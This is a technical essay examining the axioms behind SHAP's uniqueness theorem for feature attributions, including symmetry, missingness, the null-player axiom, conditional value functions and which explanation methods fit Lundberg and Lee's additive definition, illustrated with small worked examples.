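Hold $I$ fixed and vary $v(\{\text{fever}\})$. The second bracket does not change, so the first cannot change either. Both brackets therefore depend on $I$ alone, and

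$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = v(\{\text{fever}\}) + h(I), \qquad \phi_{\text{cough}} = v(\{\text{cough}\}) + I - h(I)$$

for some function $h$, which is the part of the interaction that goes to fever.

Consistency puts two limits on $h$. If fever's contribution in second place rises and its contribution in first place stays the same, $I$ rises, so $h$ must not fall as $I$ rises. If instead the contribution in first place rises by $d$ and the other stays the same, $v(\{\text{fever}\})$ rises by $d$ and $I$ falls by $d$. Fever's attribution must not fall, so $h$ can drop by at most $d$. This means $h$ must never change by more than $I$ does. The same two limits make cough's attribution consistent. Any $h$ within these limits gives a rule with all three properties.

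The table lists fever's attribution first and cough's second.

| Rule | $h(I)$ | Sickness score | 80 only with both | Constant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $I/2$ | 1, 1 | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |
| Fever first | 0 | 5, −3 | 0, 80 | 0, 0 |
| Fever first with weight ¾ | $I/4$ | 3, −1 | 20, 60 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley value with +1 and −1 | $I/2 + 1$ | 2, 0 | 41, 39 | 1, −1 |
| Larger for fever, smaller for cough | $I$ if positive, otherwise 0 | 5, −3 | 80, 0 | 0, 0 |
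| Unequal split of negative interactions | $I/2$ if positive, otherwise $I/3$ | 7/3, −1/3 | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |

The rule in the last row is also from Besner. It divides a positive interaction equally between the two players, but assigns a third of a negative interaction to one and two thirds to the other.

Adding symmetry leaves only the first row. If fever and cough have the same value alone, they are interchangeable, so symmetry requires $h(I) = I - h(I)$, which gives $h(I) = I/2$. Since $h$ does not depend on the symptoms' individual values, the equal split also applies to every other model with the same interaction, including models in which fever and cough are not interchangeable.

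### Are all solutions averages over orders?

Not every rule that meets the conditions of Theorem 1 is a weighted average over orders, a question Fisher left open. For two features, a weighted average has $h(I) = qI$, where $q$ is the weight on "cough first", so the rules in the last three rows of the table are not averages. Requiring that a feature with no effect get zero excludes the added constants, but not the other two rules, which already meet that requirement.

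Game theorists studied nearly the same question long before SHAP. In 1988 Robert Weber characterized random-order values, which are averages over orders with arbitrary fixed weights. As Besner restates the result, they are exactly the rules that satisfy efficiency, the null-player axiom, additivity and monotonicity, which here means that nobody gets a negative payoff in a game where adding players never lowers the worth of a set. Weber replaced symmetry but kept additivity, which Young had dropped. Khmelnitskaya later removed symmetry from Young's theorem to try to settle an open question that she credits Hart's 1990 survey with raising.

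Khmelnitskaya proved in 1999 that, for three or more players, the rules with efficiency, marginality, coalitional monotonicity and the null-player property are exactly the random-order values. Marginality and coalitional monotonicity together are equivalent to strong monotonicity. For models with at least three features, all present, Fisher's weighted averages would therefore have been the only solutions that give nothing to a feature with no effect. Khmelnitskaya used the rule with larger and smaller contributions to show that two players are an exception.

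The theorem is false for three or more players too. Khmelnitskaya (2009), in *Erratum to: "Marginalist and efficient values for TU games"*, withdrew it because an example in her own paper refutes it. In that example, all players except the last two join in a fixed order and receive their marginal contributions. The last two, here fever and cough, then join in both orders, and the order with fever first has weight

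$$r = \tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arctan(J),$$

$$J = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{\text{cough}\}) - v(N \setminus \{\text{fever}\}) + v(N \setminus \{\text{fever}, \text{cough}\}).$$

This rule satisfies marginality, although she presented it in 1999 as a violation, and it looks like one because the weight changes with the game. $J$ is the difference between fever's marginal contributions after and before cough joins. It is also the difference between cough's marginal contributions after and before fever joins. Each player's payoff therefore depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. The rule has every property in the theorem, but its weights are not fixed.

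A numerical example adds a third feature, age, which never affects the output and so gets 0. In the sickness score, $J$ is −8 and $r$ is about 0.04, so fever gets −2.68 and cough gets 4.68. In the model that outputs 80 only when both symptoms are present, $r$ is about 0.996, so fever gets 0.32 and cough gets 79.68. A random-order value would need about 4% of its weight on orders with fever before cough to match the first result, and 99.6% to match the second.

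A simpler counterexample, without the arctangent, has all other features join first, then gives fever the larger of its two remaining contributions and cough the smaller of its own two. This rule also refutes a second theorem in the 1999 paper, which replaces the null-player property with covariance. Covariance means that multiplying all worths by a positive number multiplies all payoffs by the same number, and that a player who brings a fixed extra amount to every set it joins receives that much more. The simpler rule is covariant, but the arctangent rule is not, because its weights change when the game is rescaled.

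According to the erratum, the lemma behind the 1999 theorem is correct but does not apply to these rules. The lemma covers every combination of the players' lists of contributions, as long as the total in each order is right. Its proof gives one player an arbitrary list, a second player whatever is left, and all the others zeros. No game can produce an arbitrary list this way, because if all the other players contribute nothing, the first player's contribution can depend only on whether the second has already joined, so the list contains at most two different numbers.

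Besner showed that an efficient and strongly monotonic rule that gives everyone 0 in the zero game is a random-order value exactly when it also satisfies a condition he calls coalitional differential dependence. For two features, fever and cough, this means that the rule splits every change in their interaction between them in the same proportion, whatever the change's size or sign, which makes $h$ a straight line. Besner concedes that the condition has "a small aftertaste of weightedness". It is hard to see why anyone would insist on it unless they had already decided to average over orders.

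### The repaired theorem

Van Batenburg repairs Theorem 1 by putting symmetry back and limiting two of the conditions to the set $A$ of features present in $x$.

- Restricted symmetry: for any $i$ and $j$ in $A$, if $f_x(S \cup \{i\}) = f_x(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S \subseteq A \setminus \{i, j\}$, then $\phi_i(f, x) = \phi_j(f, x)$.
- Restricted consistency: if the difference that feature $i$ makes is at least as large under $f'$ as under $f$ for every set of present features, $\Delta_i f'_x(S) \ge \Delta_i f_x(S)$ whenever $S \subseteq A$, then its attribution under $f'$ is at least as large too.

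If $h_x$ is injective and $\phi_0 = f_x(\varnothing)$, the corrected formula (8) is the only rule that satisfies local accuracy, missingness, restricted symmetry and restricted consistency. All the counterexamples above violate restricted symmetry for the sickness score, where fever and cough are both present and interchangeable.

Symmetry has to be restricted, because the unrestricted version contradicts missingness. Consistency could have stayed as Lundberg and Lee wrote it. If we fix the model's outputs for every combination that includes an absent feature and vary only the others, then a present feature's contribution to any given set with an absent feature is the same in all the resulting models. Only its contributions to sets of present features can differ, so the original consistency condition and the restricted one are equivalent for these models. Young's theorem then applies to the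 present features, whatever the fixed outputs are. The smallest repair is therefore to fix $\phi_0$, correct formula (8) and add restricted symmetry.

### Neutrality and outside knowledge

Symmetry is hard to reject if we know only how the model responds to the features. When two features are interchangeable in the game, any difference between their attributions must come from something else, such as the column order in a spreadsheet or the wishes of whoever prepared the explanation. Without symmetry, a bank could play down one of two overlapping features in its lending model by always adding that feature last when calculating attributions.

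People who see only the outputs also seem to divide interactions evenly. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to explain the sickness score of 2. They asked another 52 to divide a \$5 profit among three men whose team earned a dollar for each point of its best individual score. The men had scored 5, 4 and 0. The most common answers matched the Shapley values, which are 1 and 1 for the symptoms and \$3, \$2 and \$0 for the men. The Shapley value splits the \$4 that either of the first two men could have earned alone evenly between them, and gives the remaining dollar to the first. These answers are weak evidence for symmetry in general, because neither story gave participants a reason to put one feature before another. A reviewer whose comments NIPS (2017) published also objected that the cases favored SHAP.

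Real features often come with such a reason. In an example from Fisher, a doctor who suspects a broken arm examines it for pain and swelling, and then orders an x-ray. Fisher gives no numbers, so suppose that the estimated probability of a fracture is 0.20 before either test, 0.70 after a positive exam alone, and 0.95 after a positive x-ray, with or without a positive exam. In the usual order, the exam adds 0.50 and the x-ray adds 0.25. If the x-ray comes first, it adds 0.75 and the exam adds nothing. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives the exam only 0.25, although doctors almost never take the x-ray first. Fisher concludes that SHAP can underestimate how much physical exams contribute in practice.

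The exam and the x-ray are not interchangeable, so the symmetry axiom does not directly constrain this model. It matters because of the interaction of −0.50, which measures how far the two tests duplicate each other. Symmetry in other models forces the rule to assign half of that overlap to each test, whereas the usual order assigns all of it to the x-ray.

Fisher's COVID-19 example has numbers of its own, and he notes that clinics rarely take a nasal swab before checking for fever and cough. Lowering the weight of the orders that begin with the swab has the following effect:

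| Orders with equal weight | No cough | Fever | Positive swab |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | −0.033 | 0.072 | 0.842 |
| The four that do not begin with the swab | −0.040 | 0.0875 | 0.8325 |
| The two that end with the swab | −0.050 | 0.100 | 0.830 |

The swab accounts for most of the prediction in every row, but the fever's attribution is about 40% higher in the last row than in the first. Someone deciding whether temperature checks are worthwhile would want the last row, because it describes how the clinic works.

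Fisher also explains why symmetry is easier to defend for teams than for features. If a player costs more to recruit than another, we can subtract the cost from the worth of every set that includes that player, and the order of recruitment no longer matters. We can't subtract the cost of a swab from the prediction, because the cost is in dollars and the prediction is a probability. The order of measurement often reflects such costs, which the game leaves out.

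Causal knowledge can supply an order too. Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which drop the symmetry axiom and weight the orders according to the known causal structure, for example by admitting only orders in which causes come before their effects. In the earlier example, the model is $f(x) = x_1$ and the second feature is an exact copy of the first. Conditioning on the features present makes the two interchangeable, so the Shapley value gives each ½. If the first feature causes the second, admitting only causes-first orders gives the first feature 1 and the second 0.

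But if the causation runs the other way, the same principle gives 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, which the model never reads. This may be a good answer to where the prediction originated in the world, but it is a bad one for a developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses. If absent features take their average value instead, every order gives 1 to the first feature and 0 to the second.

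Another axiom can replace symmetry and still give a unique solution. Fisher asks whether some variation of the symmetry condition would single out other weights on the orders, and one already existed in game theory. Shapley introduced weighted values in 1953, in which each player has a positive weight and the members of a set divide its coefficient in proportion to their weights. Besner draws on a matching axiom from Nowak and Radzik, which requires that players who contribute nothing unless all of them are present receive payoffs in proportion to their weights. With this axiom in place of symmetry, Young's induction works as before, except that the players who share a remainder divide it in that proportion.

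If fever has weight 3 and cough has weight 1, the −8 in the sickness score splits into −6 and −2, so fever gets −1 and cough gets 3. In the model that outputs 80 only with both symptoms, fever gets 60 and cough gets 20. The feature with the larger weight gets a larger share of the interaction, which lowers its attribution when the interaction is negative.

Fisher suspects researchers may find it easier to choose weights on the orders directly than to look for an axiom that implies them. In either case they need a source for the weights. A hospital could take them from its records of which test came first. The pixels of a photograph usually have no such record, so equal weights are the obvious default.

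## Missingness and the null player

Once symmetry is restored to Theorem 1, missingness adds very little. It concerns only features that the simplified input $x'$ marks as absent, and most explanations have no such features. The null-player axiom from game theory is much stronger, since it gives zero to any player who never changes the worth of a set. Several authors have called this axiom missingness, which makes it hard to tell what the SHAP properties imply about a feature that has no effect.

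### Features marked absent

A row of tabular data usually has a value in every column. Every entry of $x'$ is then 1, so the premise of missingness, $x'_i = 0$, never holds, and any rule satisfies the property, even one that assigns arbitrary attributions. Christoph Molnar notes in his textbook chapter *SHAP* that the entries for the input being explained should all be 1. He also reports that Lundberg called missingness a "minor book-keeping property" in a discussion on the SHAP library's GitHub page. In their 2019 paper on trees, Lundberg and colleagues call it "a trivial property satisfied by all previous explanation methods".

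Where an entry of $x'$ is 0, local accuracy allows any attribution for that feature, and missingness only sets it to 0. Uniqueness requires a fixed value, because two rules that differ only in the attributions of absent features are still different rules. But fixing the value does not affect the features that are present. Given any rule with local accuracy and consistency, one can replace every absent feature's attribution with 0 and keep the rest. The sum in local accuracy does not change, and an attribution that is always 0 never decreases, so the new rule keeps both properties and also satisfies missingness.

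Assigning attributions only to present features would give the same result. Fisher does this in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*. He assumes that every feature is present, restates Theorem 1 with only local accuracy and consistency, and notes that this simplification does not change the result in substance.

Molnar's *SHAP* chapter adds that missingness matters in practice only for constant features. If every patient in the data comes from the same hospital, the value that replaces "hospital" when it is marked absent always equals the patient's own value. The model therefore receives the same input whether the feature is marked present or absent, and the feature's Shapley value is 0 either way.

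Missing measurements are a less harmless case. Van Batenburg gives a failed measurement as an example of an absent feature and says that such data should not count as important for the output. But a model can respond to the gap itself. Suppose a risk score starts at 10, adds 20 for a fever, and subtracts 5 if nobody ordered a blood test, because doctors tend to order the test for patients who worry them. A patient with a fever and no test scores 25. The analyst can describe the missing test in two ways:

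| Treatment of the missing test | Baseline | Fever | Blood test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent feature | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Present feature with the value "not done" | 7.5 | 20 | −2.5 |

The second row assumes that half of all patients had the test, that its result does not affect the score, and that the filler for the test averages over all patients. The filler for fever is "no fever" in both rows. Both explanations add up to 25, but in the first one the baseline includes the effect of not having the test. Missingness requires the zero once the analyst has marked the test as absent, but it does not determine whether the analyst should mark it that way.

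### Deriving the null-player axiom

Unlike missingness, the null-player axiom also applies to features that are present, such as a third symptom that never changes the sickness score. The null-player axiom follows from efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity.

The derivation uses the zero game, where efficiency and symmetry give every player a payoff of 0, as in the first step of Young's induction. A null player's marginal contributions are all 0, just as they are in the zero game. Strong monotonicity implies marginality, so the player's payoff is the same in both games and is therefore 0.

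For models, the zero game corresponds to a constant output. A feature that contributes nothing must therefore get the same amount as it would in a constant model. Symmetry is used only to show that this amount is 0. One could instead assume that every feature gets zero in a constant model, which is far weaker than symmetry and hard to dispute. For consistent rules, this assumption is equivalent to the null-player axiom, since every feature is a null player in a constant model.

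The axiom also limits the attributions of features that do contribute. In a game where fever adds 5 to any set it joins and cough adds nothing, cough is a null player and gets 0, so by efficiency fever gets 5. In the sickness score, fever's contributions are 5 and −3. Neither exceeds 5, so by strong monotonicity fever gets at most 5. Comparing the score with a game in which fever always adds −3 shows that fever gets at least −3. The same argument works for any game, so a rule that satisfies efficiency, strong monotonicity and the null-player axiom keeps a player's payoff between the player's smallest and largest marginal contributions.

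Without symmetry, the payoffs in the zero game need not be 0, as with the rule that adds constants to the Shapley values. If the constants are 10 for fever and −10 for cough, fever gets 11 in the sickness score, more than it contributes in any order. Missingness prevents this only if exactly one feature is present. All the others then get 0, so by local accuracy the present feature gets the whole difference from the baseline, which is 0 if that feature contributes nothing.

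Consistency does not imply linearity, the null-player axiom or symmetry, even together with local accuracy and missingness. The rule with added constants violates linearity and the null-player axiom, and crediting features in a fixed order violates symmetry. Molnar's *SHAP* chapter, citing Lundberg and Lee's supplement, incorrectly states that all three follow from consistency (it calls the null-player axiom "Dummy").

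### Symmetry against missingness

Restoring symmetry is not as simple as copying the axiom from game theory, because it can contradict missingness. Van Batenburg proves this with two features, of which only the first is present, so $x' = (1, 0)$. His model has these values:

$$f_x(\varnothing) = 0, \quad f_x(\{1\}) = f_x(\{2\}) = 1, \quad f_x(\{1, 2\}) = 2.$$

A spam filter that adds one point for "free" and one for "winner" gives an email containing only "free" a score of 1, against a baseline of 0. Missingness gives the absent word "winner" an attribution of 0. The two words are interchangeable in the filter, so symmetry gives "free" 0 as well. But local accuracy requires the attributions to add up to 1, so no rule can have all three properties.

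Symmetry and missingness conflict over the attribution for "winner", which local accuracy does not constrain. "Free" has to get 1 because it is the only word present. Symmetry then requires 1 for "winner" too, while missingness requires 0.

Van Batenburg's restricted symmetry removes the contradiction by comparing only features that are present, and only their contributions to sets of present features. The email has only one present feature, so there is no pair to compare, and "free" can get 1 while "winner" gets 0. Lundberg and Lee's supplement does not specify which features and sets the symmetry condition covers, so Van Batenburg filled in the details from their definition of consistency, which covers all features and sets. He does not claim that they wrote down the contradictory version.

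The proof also depends on what it means to switch on an absent feature. In van Batenburg's model, setting the second entry to 1 adds a point, as if somebody had inserted "winner" into the email. Under the usual mapping for word counts, a one restores the word's original count, and the original count of an absent word is zero. Switching on "winner" then does nothing:

| Words switched on | Mapping that inserts the word | Mapping that restores the original count |
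|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| free | 1 | 1 |
| winner | 1 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 1 |

In the last column the words are no longer interchangeable, so the contradiction disappears. More generally, every absent feature is a null player under a mapping that restores original values, so the Shapley value computed over all features, present and absent, satisfies local accuracy, missingness and unrestricted symmetry. Van Batenburg's proof does not cover such mappings because he requires $h_x$ to be injective.

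### Two conditions under one name

Under the word-count mapping, missingness is a special case of the null-player axiom, which may be one reason why authors have run the two together. The clearest example is Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*. Their Property 2 has the title "Missingness", but its premise is that

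$$f(h_x(z')) = f(h_x(z' \setminus j)) \quad \text{for every } z',$$

and its conclusion is that feature $j$ gets zero. This is the null-player axiom, since the premise concerns the feature's marginal contributions and does not mention $x'$. Pelegrina and colleagues refer readers to the original SHAP paper for the proofs, although the property there is different. An online textbook chapter, *Shapley Values and Additive Explanations*, lists "Dummy (missingness)" as a single axiom for features with no marginal effect.

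Lundberg and colleagues made the same substitution in the 2019 paper on trees. They call missingness trivial in the main text, but in the Methods section they define it by the condition that $f_x(S \cup i) = f_x(S)$ for all subsets $S$ of features. They describe this as "similar to null effects in game theory", although it is exactly the null-player condition. They also give "additivity" as the game-theoretic name for local accuracy, but game theorists call that property efficiency.

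Replacing missingness with the null-player axiom strengthens the assumptions of Theorem 1, but the theorem is still false. The axiom excludes the rule with added constants. It does not exclude attribution in a fixed order, because a feature that never changes the output gets zero at any position in the order. Adding symmetry makes the theorem true, but the null-player axiom is then redundant because it follows from the other conditions.

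Lundberg and colleagues write that all earlier local methods they know of satisfy missingness. This is easy to accept under the original definition, but the Saabas method can violate missingness as their Methods section defines it. The Saabas method credits each change in expected output along a tree's path to the feature at that split.

Here is an example. Half of all patients have a normal temperature, a quarter have a mild fever and a quarter have a high fever. Half have a rash, independently of their temperature. The score is 4 for a mild fever with a rash, 12 for a high fever with a rash, and 0 for everyone else. Consider a patient with a mild fever and a rash:

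| What is known about the patient | Expected score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 2 |
| temperature | 2 |
| rash | 4 |
| temperature and rash | 4 |

Learning this patient's temperature never changes the expected score, so temperature is a null player. Its Shapley value is 0 and the rash gets 2. If a tree tests for any fever, then for a rash, and then for a high fever, the expected score along the patient's path goes from 2 to 4, then to 8, and back to 4. The Saabas method credits temperature with the first and last changes, which sum to $2 - 4 = -2$, and the rash with 4.

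The violation arises because the tree tests temperature twice, with the rash in between. Lundberg and colleagues' formula for Saabas values obscures this because it compares sets of known features, and testing a known feature again does not change the set. Taken literally, the formula gives 0 and 2 here, which does not match their description of the method as following the changes from node to node.

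The example also shows the difference between a null player and a feature that equals its filler. The model uses temperature heavily, and this patient's temperature is neither typical nor neutral. But a mild fever is worse than a normal temperature and better than a high fever, and these two effects happen to cancel in the average.

### Features the model ignores

The axiom that a feature with no effect gets zero refers to effects in the game. A feature that the model ignores, such as a column that no part of the program reads, may not be a null player in the game, depending on how absent features are treated. The table shows which guarantees the Shapley value gives under two treatments.

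| A present feature gets zero if | One fixed filler value | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| all its marginal contributions are zero | yes | yes |
| its value equals its filler or average | yes | not always |
| the model ignores it | yes | not always |

Switching an ignored feature on or off cannot change the output if the filler is fixed or drawn from the data without regard to the features that are present. It can change the output under a conditional expectation, because the value of an ignored feature can carry information about a feature the model uses. In the earlier example, the model is $f(x) = x_1$ and the second feature is an exact copy of the first, so conditioning gives each of them half the credit.

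An exact copy is an extreme case, but the effect only needs correlation. Let the two features be jointly normal with mean zero, unit variance and correlation $\rho$, and keep the model $f(x) = x_1$. If only $x_2$ is known, the expected output is $\rho x_2$. Once $x_1$ is known, $x_2$ adds nothing. The Shapley values are therefore

$$\phi_1 = x_1 - \tfrac12 \rho x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12 \rho x_2.$$

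With $\rho = 0.5$ and the input $(0, 2)$, the first feature gets −0.5 and the second gets 0.5. The output and the first feature, which is the only one the model uses, are both at their average of 0. Yet the explanation shows two offsetting effects, one of them from a feature the model doesn't use. The null-player axiom still holds, because $x_2$ contributes $\rho x_2 = 1$ when it comes first and so is not a null player.

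Molnar's *SHAP* chapter credits this objection to Sundararajan and Najmi and to Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum, who published it in 2020. Both groups favor value functions that do not use correlations between present and absent features. Sarpong and Commey write that these agree with conditional value functions only when the features are independent.

The chapter presents the problem as one that affects TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for trees. That is only partly right. The path-dependent version never gives credit to a feature that no tree splits on, because such a feature cannot change the route through any tree. It can give credit to a feature that appears in a tree without affecting the output. Suppose two yes-or-no features are each "yes" half the time and agree for 90% of patients, and the output is 1 if the first is "yes" and 0 otherwise. For a patient with "yes"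 for both, the attributions are:

| Method | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree splits only on the first feature | 0.5 | 0 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree splits on the second feature, then the first | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Exact conditional expectation, either tree | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A random forest can grow the second tree because it considers only some of the features at each split. So path-dependent TreeSHAP does not reliably assign zero to features without influence or reproduce the conditional expectation.

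### The case for conditional values

Defenders of conditional values reply that the alternative tests the model on inputs that cannot occur. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* likewise argues for explanations that stay within the range of realistic data. Molnar's *SHAP* chapter warns about crediting unused features, but it also concedes that ignoring the dependence between features can put weight on unlikely inputs and make the results unreliable.

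This can be serious when one feature is an exact copy of the other. Since $x_1 = x_2$ in all the data, the three models below return the same output for every real input. Both features average zero, and the input being explained is again $(1, 1)$.

| Model | Attributions, absent features at their average | Attributions, conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
| $x_2$ | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |
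| $101x_1 - 100x_2$ | 101, −100 | ½, ½ |

The attributions of 101 and −100 correctly describe the third model's formula, but they are a strange description of a model that returns the value of its first feature on every input it will ever receive. The three models give identical outputs on the training data, so which one a developer gets may depend on incidental details of the training procedure.

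A locally accurate method with the average output as its baseline cannot both give zero to all ignored features and give equal attributions to models that agree on all real inputs, whatever filler it uses. If it gives zero to ignored features, it must give $(1, 0)$ for the model $x_1$ and $(0, 1)$ for the model $x_2$, even though these models agree on all real inputs. The uniqueness theorem gives no reason to prefer either requirement, because the Shapley value satisfies the null-player axiom in whichever game one constructs.

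The objection to conditional values seems decisive for the narrower question of whether a model uses a feature. If a bank says that its lending model ignores an applicant's sex, a nonzero conditional attribution for sex does not contradict the bank, because it may only reflect a correlation between sex and income, which the model does use. An auditor looking for that kind of indirect influence might find the attribution useful, but would still have to check separately whether the model uses sex directly.

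Conditional values are also harder to compute. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) discusses three approximations: training separate models for different sets of features, hiding features during training, and fitting a surrogate model. Training separate models quickly becomes impractical because the number of sets doubles with every added feature. The paper calls the second technique "missingness during training", yet another use of the word that is unrelated to Lundberg and Lee's property. Errors in any of these approximations can raise or lower the credit an ignored feature gets.

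### Features that cannot change this output

A related criticism applies even when the features are independent, so that conditioning makes no difference. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, defend earlier examples of classifiers whose exact SHAP scores could mislead decision-makers, because features with no influence on a prediction can get higher scores than the most influential ones.

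A shop's delivery fee shows how this can happen. Members pay \$1, with or without a coupon. Non-members pay \$4, or nothing if they have a coupon. Half the customers are members and half have coupons, independently of each other. For a member with a coupon, the expected fee is:

| What is known about the customer | Expected fee |
|---|---|
| nothing | \$1.50 |
| member | \$1.00 |
| has a coupon | \$0.50 |
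| member with a coupon | \$1.00 |

Membership guarantees the \$1 fee, with or without a coupon. But membership contributes −\$0.50 when added first and +\$0.50 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0. The coupon contributes −\$1.00 when added first and nothing when added second, so its Shapley value is −\$0.50, the whole difference between this fee and the average fee. Someone who ranks the features by these values would conclude that the coupon determined the fee.

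According to Létoffé and colleagues, critics could consider the earlier examples artificial because the classifiers' classes had to be treated as numbers. Their 2024 paper therefore uses Boolean classifiers, which output only true or false. The delivery example becomes Boolean if the output is 1 when the customer pays anything and 0 otherwise. For the member with a coupon, membership then gets 3/8 and the coupon gets −1/8. The ranking is now sensible, but the coupon's attribution is still nonzero even though the coupon cannot change whether this customer pays.

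*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025), by the same three researchers, attributes the problem to the value function rather than to Shapley's formula. The paper argues that the alternatives proposed by Janzing and colleagues and by Sundararajan and Najmi also have critical limitations, and it offers corrected SHAP scores. A simple value function in the same spirit would assign a set of features 1 if their values guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. Membership is then worth 1 with or without the coupon, and the coupon alone is worth 0. The coupon is therefore a null player, and the Shapley value gives 1 to membership and 0 to the coupon. These scores rank the features as most people would expect, but they no longer add up to the \$0.50 difference between the average fee and this customer's fee.

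The original attributions are a defensible measure of how each fact moves the expected fee away from the average, since a coupon does make a low fee more likely for a customer whose membership is unknown, but they don't show which facts determined this customer's fee. Membership's attribution of 0 also doesn't mean that membership had no effect. The null-player axiom guarantees that a player whose contributions are all zero gets zero, but a player can also get zero because its contributions cancel.

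## What counts as an additive feature attribution method

Lundberg and Lee can use the uniqueness theorem to argue against LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation only because they first classify all three as additive feature attribution methods. Their argument depends on a definition that meaningfully restricts which methods belong to this class, but Definition 1 restricts membership very little.

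### Any list of numbers fits

Definition 1 requires an explanation model of the form $g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$. Choosing such a function means choosing the $M + 1$ numbers $\phi_0, \dots, \phi_M$. Each function corresponds to exactly one set of numbers, because $\phi_0$ is the value of $g$ with no features present and $\phi_i$ is the change when feature $i$ alone is switched on. Every method that returns one number per feature therefore has an explanation model of this form, whatever the choice of $\phi_0$.

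Suppose a program rolls a die for each symptom and gets 4 for fever and 6 for cough. With $\phi_0 = 0$, its explanation model is $4z'_{\text{fever}} + 6z'_{\text{cough}}$. This meets Definition 1 because it is a linear function of binary variables, even though the program never computed the sickness score it is supposed to explain.

Lundberg and Lee write that with methods of this form, the sum of the attributions approximates the output $f(x)$. This doesn't follow from the form, since the dice add up to 10 and the score is 2. One could read the requirement into the term "explanation model", which they define as "any interpretable approximation of the original model". But they don't say how close the approximation must be, and a strict standard would be hard for the Shapley value itself to meet. Over the four combinations of symptoms, the Shapley explanation has a total squared error of 32.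 An explanation that gives both symptoms 0 and sets the constant to 3, the average of the four outputs, has an error of 18.

Local accuracy does not exclude the dice-rolling program either. The program can roll a 4 for fever and give cough the remainder, −2. Suppose it keeps the 4 for every model, and a revised score gives 1 for fever alone, 1 for both symptoms and still 5 for cough alone. Cough's contribution stays at 5 on its own and rises from −3 to 0 when added to fever. Neither contribution has fallen, but cough's attribution drops from −2 to −3, which violates consistency.

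The additive form excludes methods that don't assign numbers to features. Anchors, for example, returns a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same, so Sarpong and Commey treat it as a boundary case. They also set apart SAGE, which scores each feature's contribution to a model's performance over a whole dataset. SAGE's scores would fit the formula, but they fall outside Lundberg and Lee's class, only because Lundberg and Lee are concerned with single predictions.

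### Fitting and rewriting

LIME belongs to the class because it fits an additive function $g$ to the model over many sampled vectors $z'$ and uses the coefficients of $g$ as the attributions. In their 2016 workshop paper, Lundberg and Lee introduced the additive form as an assumption about $g$ in LIME's fitting problem. There the form rules out explanation models with interactions, and the fit at other values of $z'$ determines which additive function LIME selects. In 2017 they used the form to define the whole class, without requiring the fitting.

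Lundberg and Lee rewrite the other five methods to fit the definition. DeepLIFT computes its contributions by a backward pass through the network. They set each $\phi_i$ equal to a contribution and $\phi_0$ equal to the output at the reference input, which gives a function of the required form. For layer-wise relevance propagation, they rely on an observation by DeepLIFT's developers that the method is equivalent to DeepLIFT with all reference activations set to zero.

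| Method | How the numbers arise | What a zero in $z'$ means |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | regression on sampled vectors | for text, a word count of zero; for images, the average of neighbouring pixels |
| DeepLIFT | backward pass | a reference value that the user chooses |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | backward pass | the value 0 |
| Shapley regression values | Shapley's formula | a model trained without the feature |
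| Shapley sampling values | Shapley's formula, by sampling | an average over samples from the training data |
| Quantitative Input Influence | Shapley's formula, by sampling | a draw from the feature's own distribution |

The difference affects how to read $g$. For a patient with both symptoms, LIME's $g(1, 0)$ estimates what the model would output with fever alone. DeepLIFT's $g(1, 0)$ is the reference output plus fever's contribution, and the method is not designed to make this sum approximate the model's output with fever alone.

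Shapley regression values fit the notation least well. They require training a separate model for every set of features, so their attributions describe the training procedure as much as a model, and there is no single $f$ that could take the filled-in inputs produced by a mapping $h_x$.

### What the theorem needs beyond the form

Taimeskhanov and Garreau define a feature attribution method as any mapping from inputs and models to lists of numbers. The uniqueness theorem needs such a mapping because consistency compares the attributions a method gives for two different models, so it can't be judged from a single list.

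Two runs of LIME with different random samples can give different attributions for the same prediction. To treat LIME as a rule, one has to fix the sample or use the result that an unlimited sample would give. DeepLIFT applies only to neural networks, but these can reproduce any table of outputs for the sets of present features, so this restriction matters less than a restriction to linear models would. Linear models have no interactions between features, so the attributions from a method limited to them could not show how it divides an interaction.

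The rule must also depend on the model only through $f_x$, the outputs with each set of features present. Integrated gradients fail this condition. The method moves from a baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up each feature's effect on the output along the way. Take the input $(1, 1)$, the baseline $(0, 0)$ and these two models:

| Model | Output with neither or one feature present | Output with both | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
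|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| $x_1^2x_2$ | 0 | 1 | ⅔, ⅓ | ½, ½ |

The games are identical, so consistency requires the same attributions. Integrated gradients, however, move a sixth of the credit from the second feature to the first. A locally accurate method that uses any information outside $f_x$ to divide the credit is inconsistent for the same reason.

That is a weak reason to call such a method defective. Integrated gradients depend on how the output grows between the baseline and the input, and the models really do differ in this. Sarpong and Commey point out that integrated gradients equal the Aumann–Shapley value, a rule for sharing costs when quantities vary continuously. Lundberg and Lee's definition of consistency assumes that the $2^M$ outputs of $f_x$ contain everything relevant about the model. A user who cares about the model's behaviour between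 the baseline and the input need not accept that assumption.

Finally, the rule must use the same mapping $h_x$ for all the models being compared, because consistency is defined for a single mapping. For $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, Sarpong and Commey show that integrated gradients give $(½, ½)$ from the baseline $(0, 0)$ but $(0, 1)$ from the baseline $(1, 0)$. The Shapley value changes in the same way. Each answer is the unique one for its mapping, and the theorem gives no basis for ranking them.

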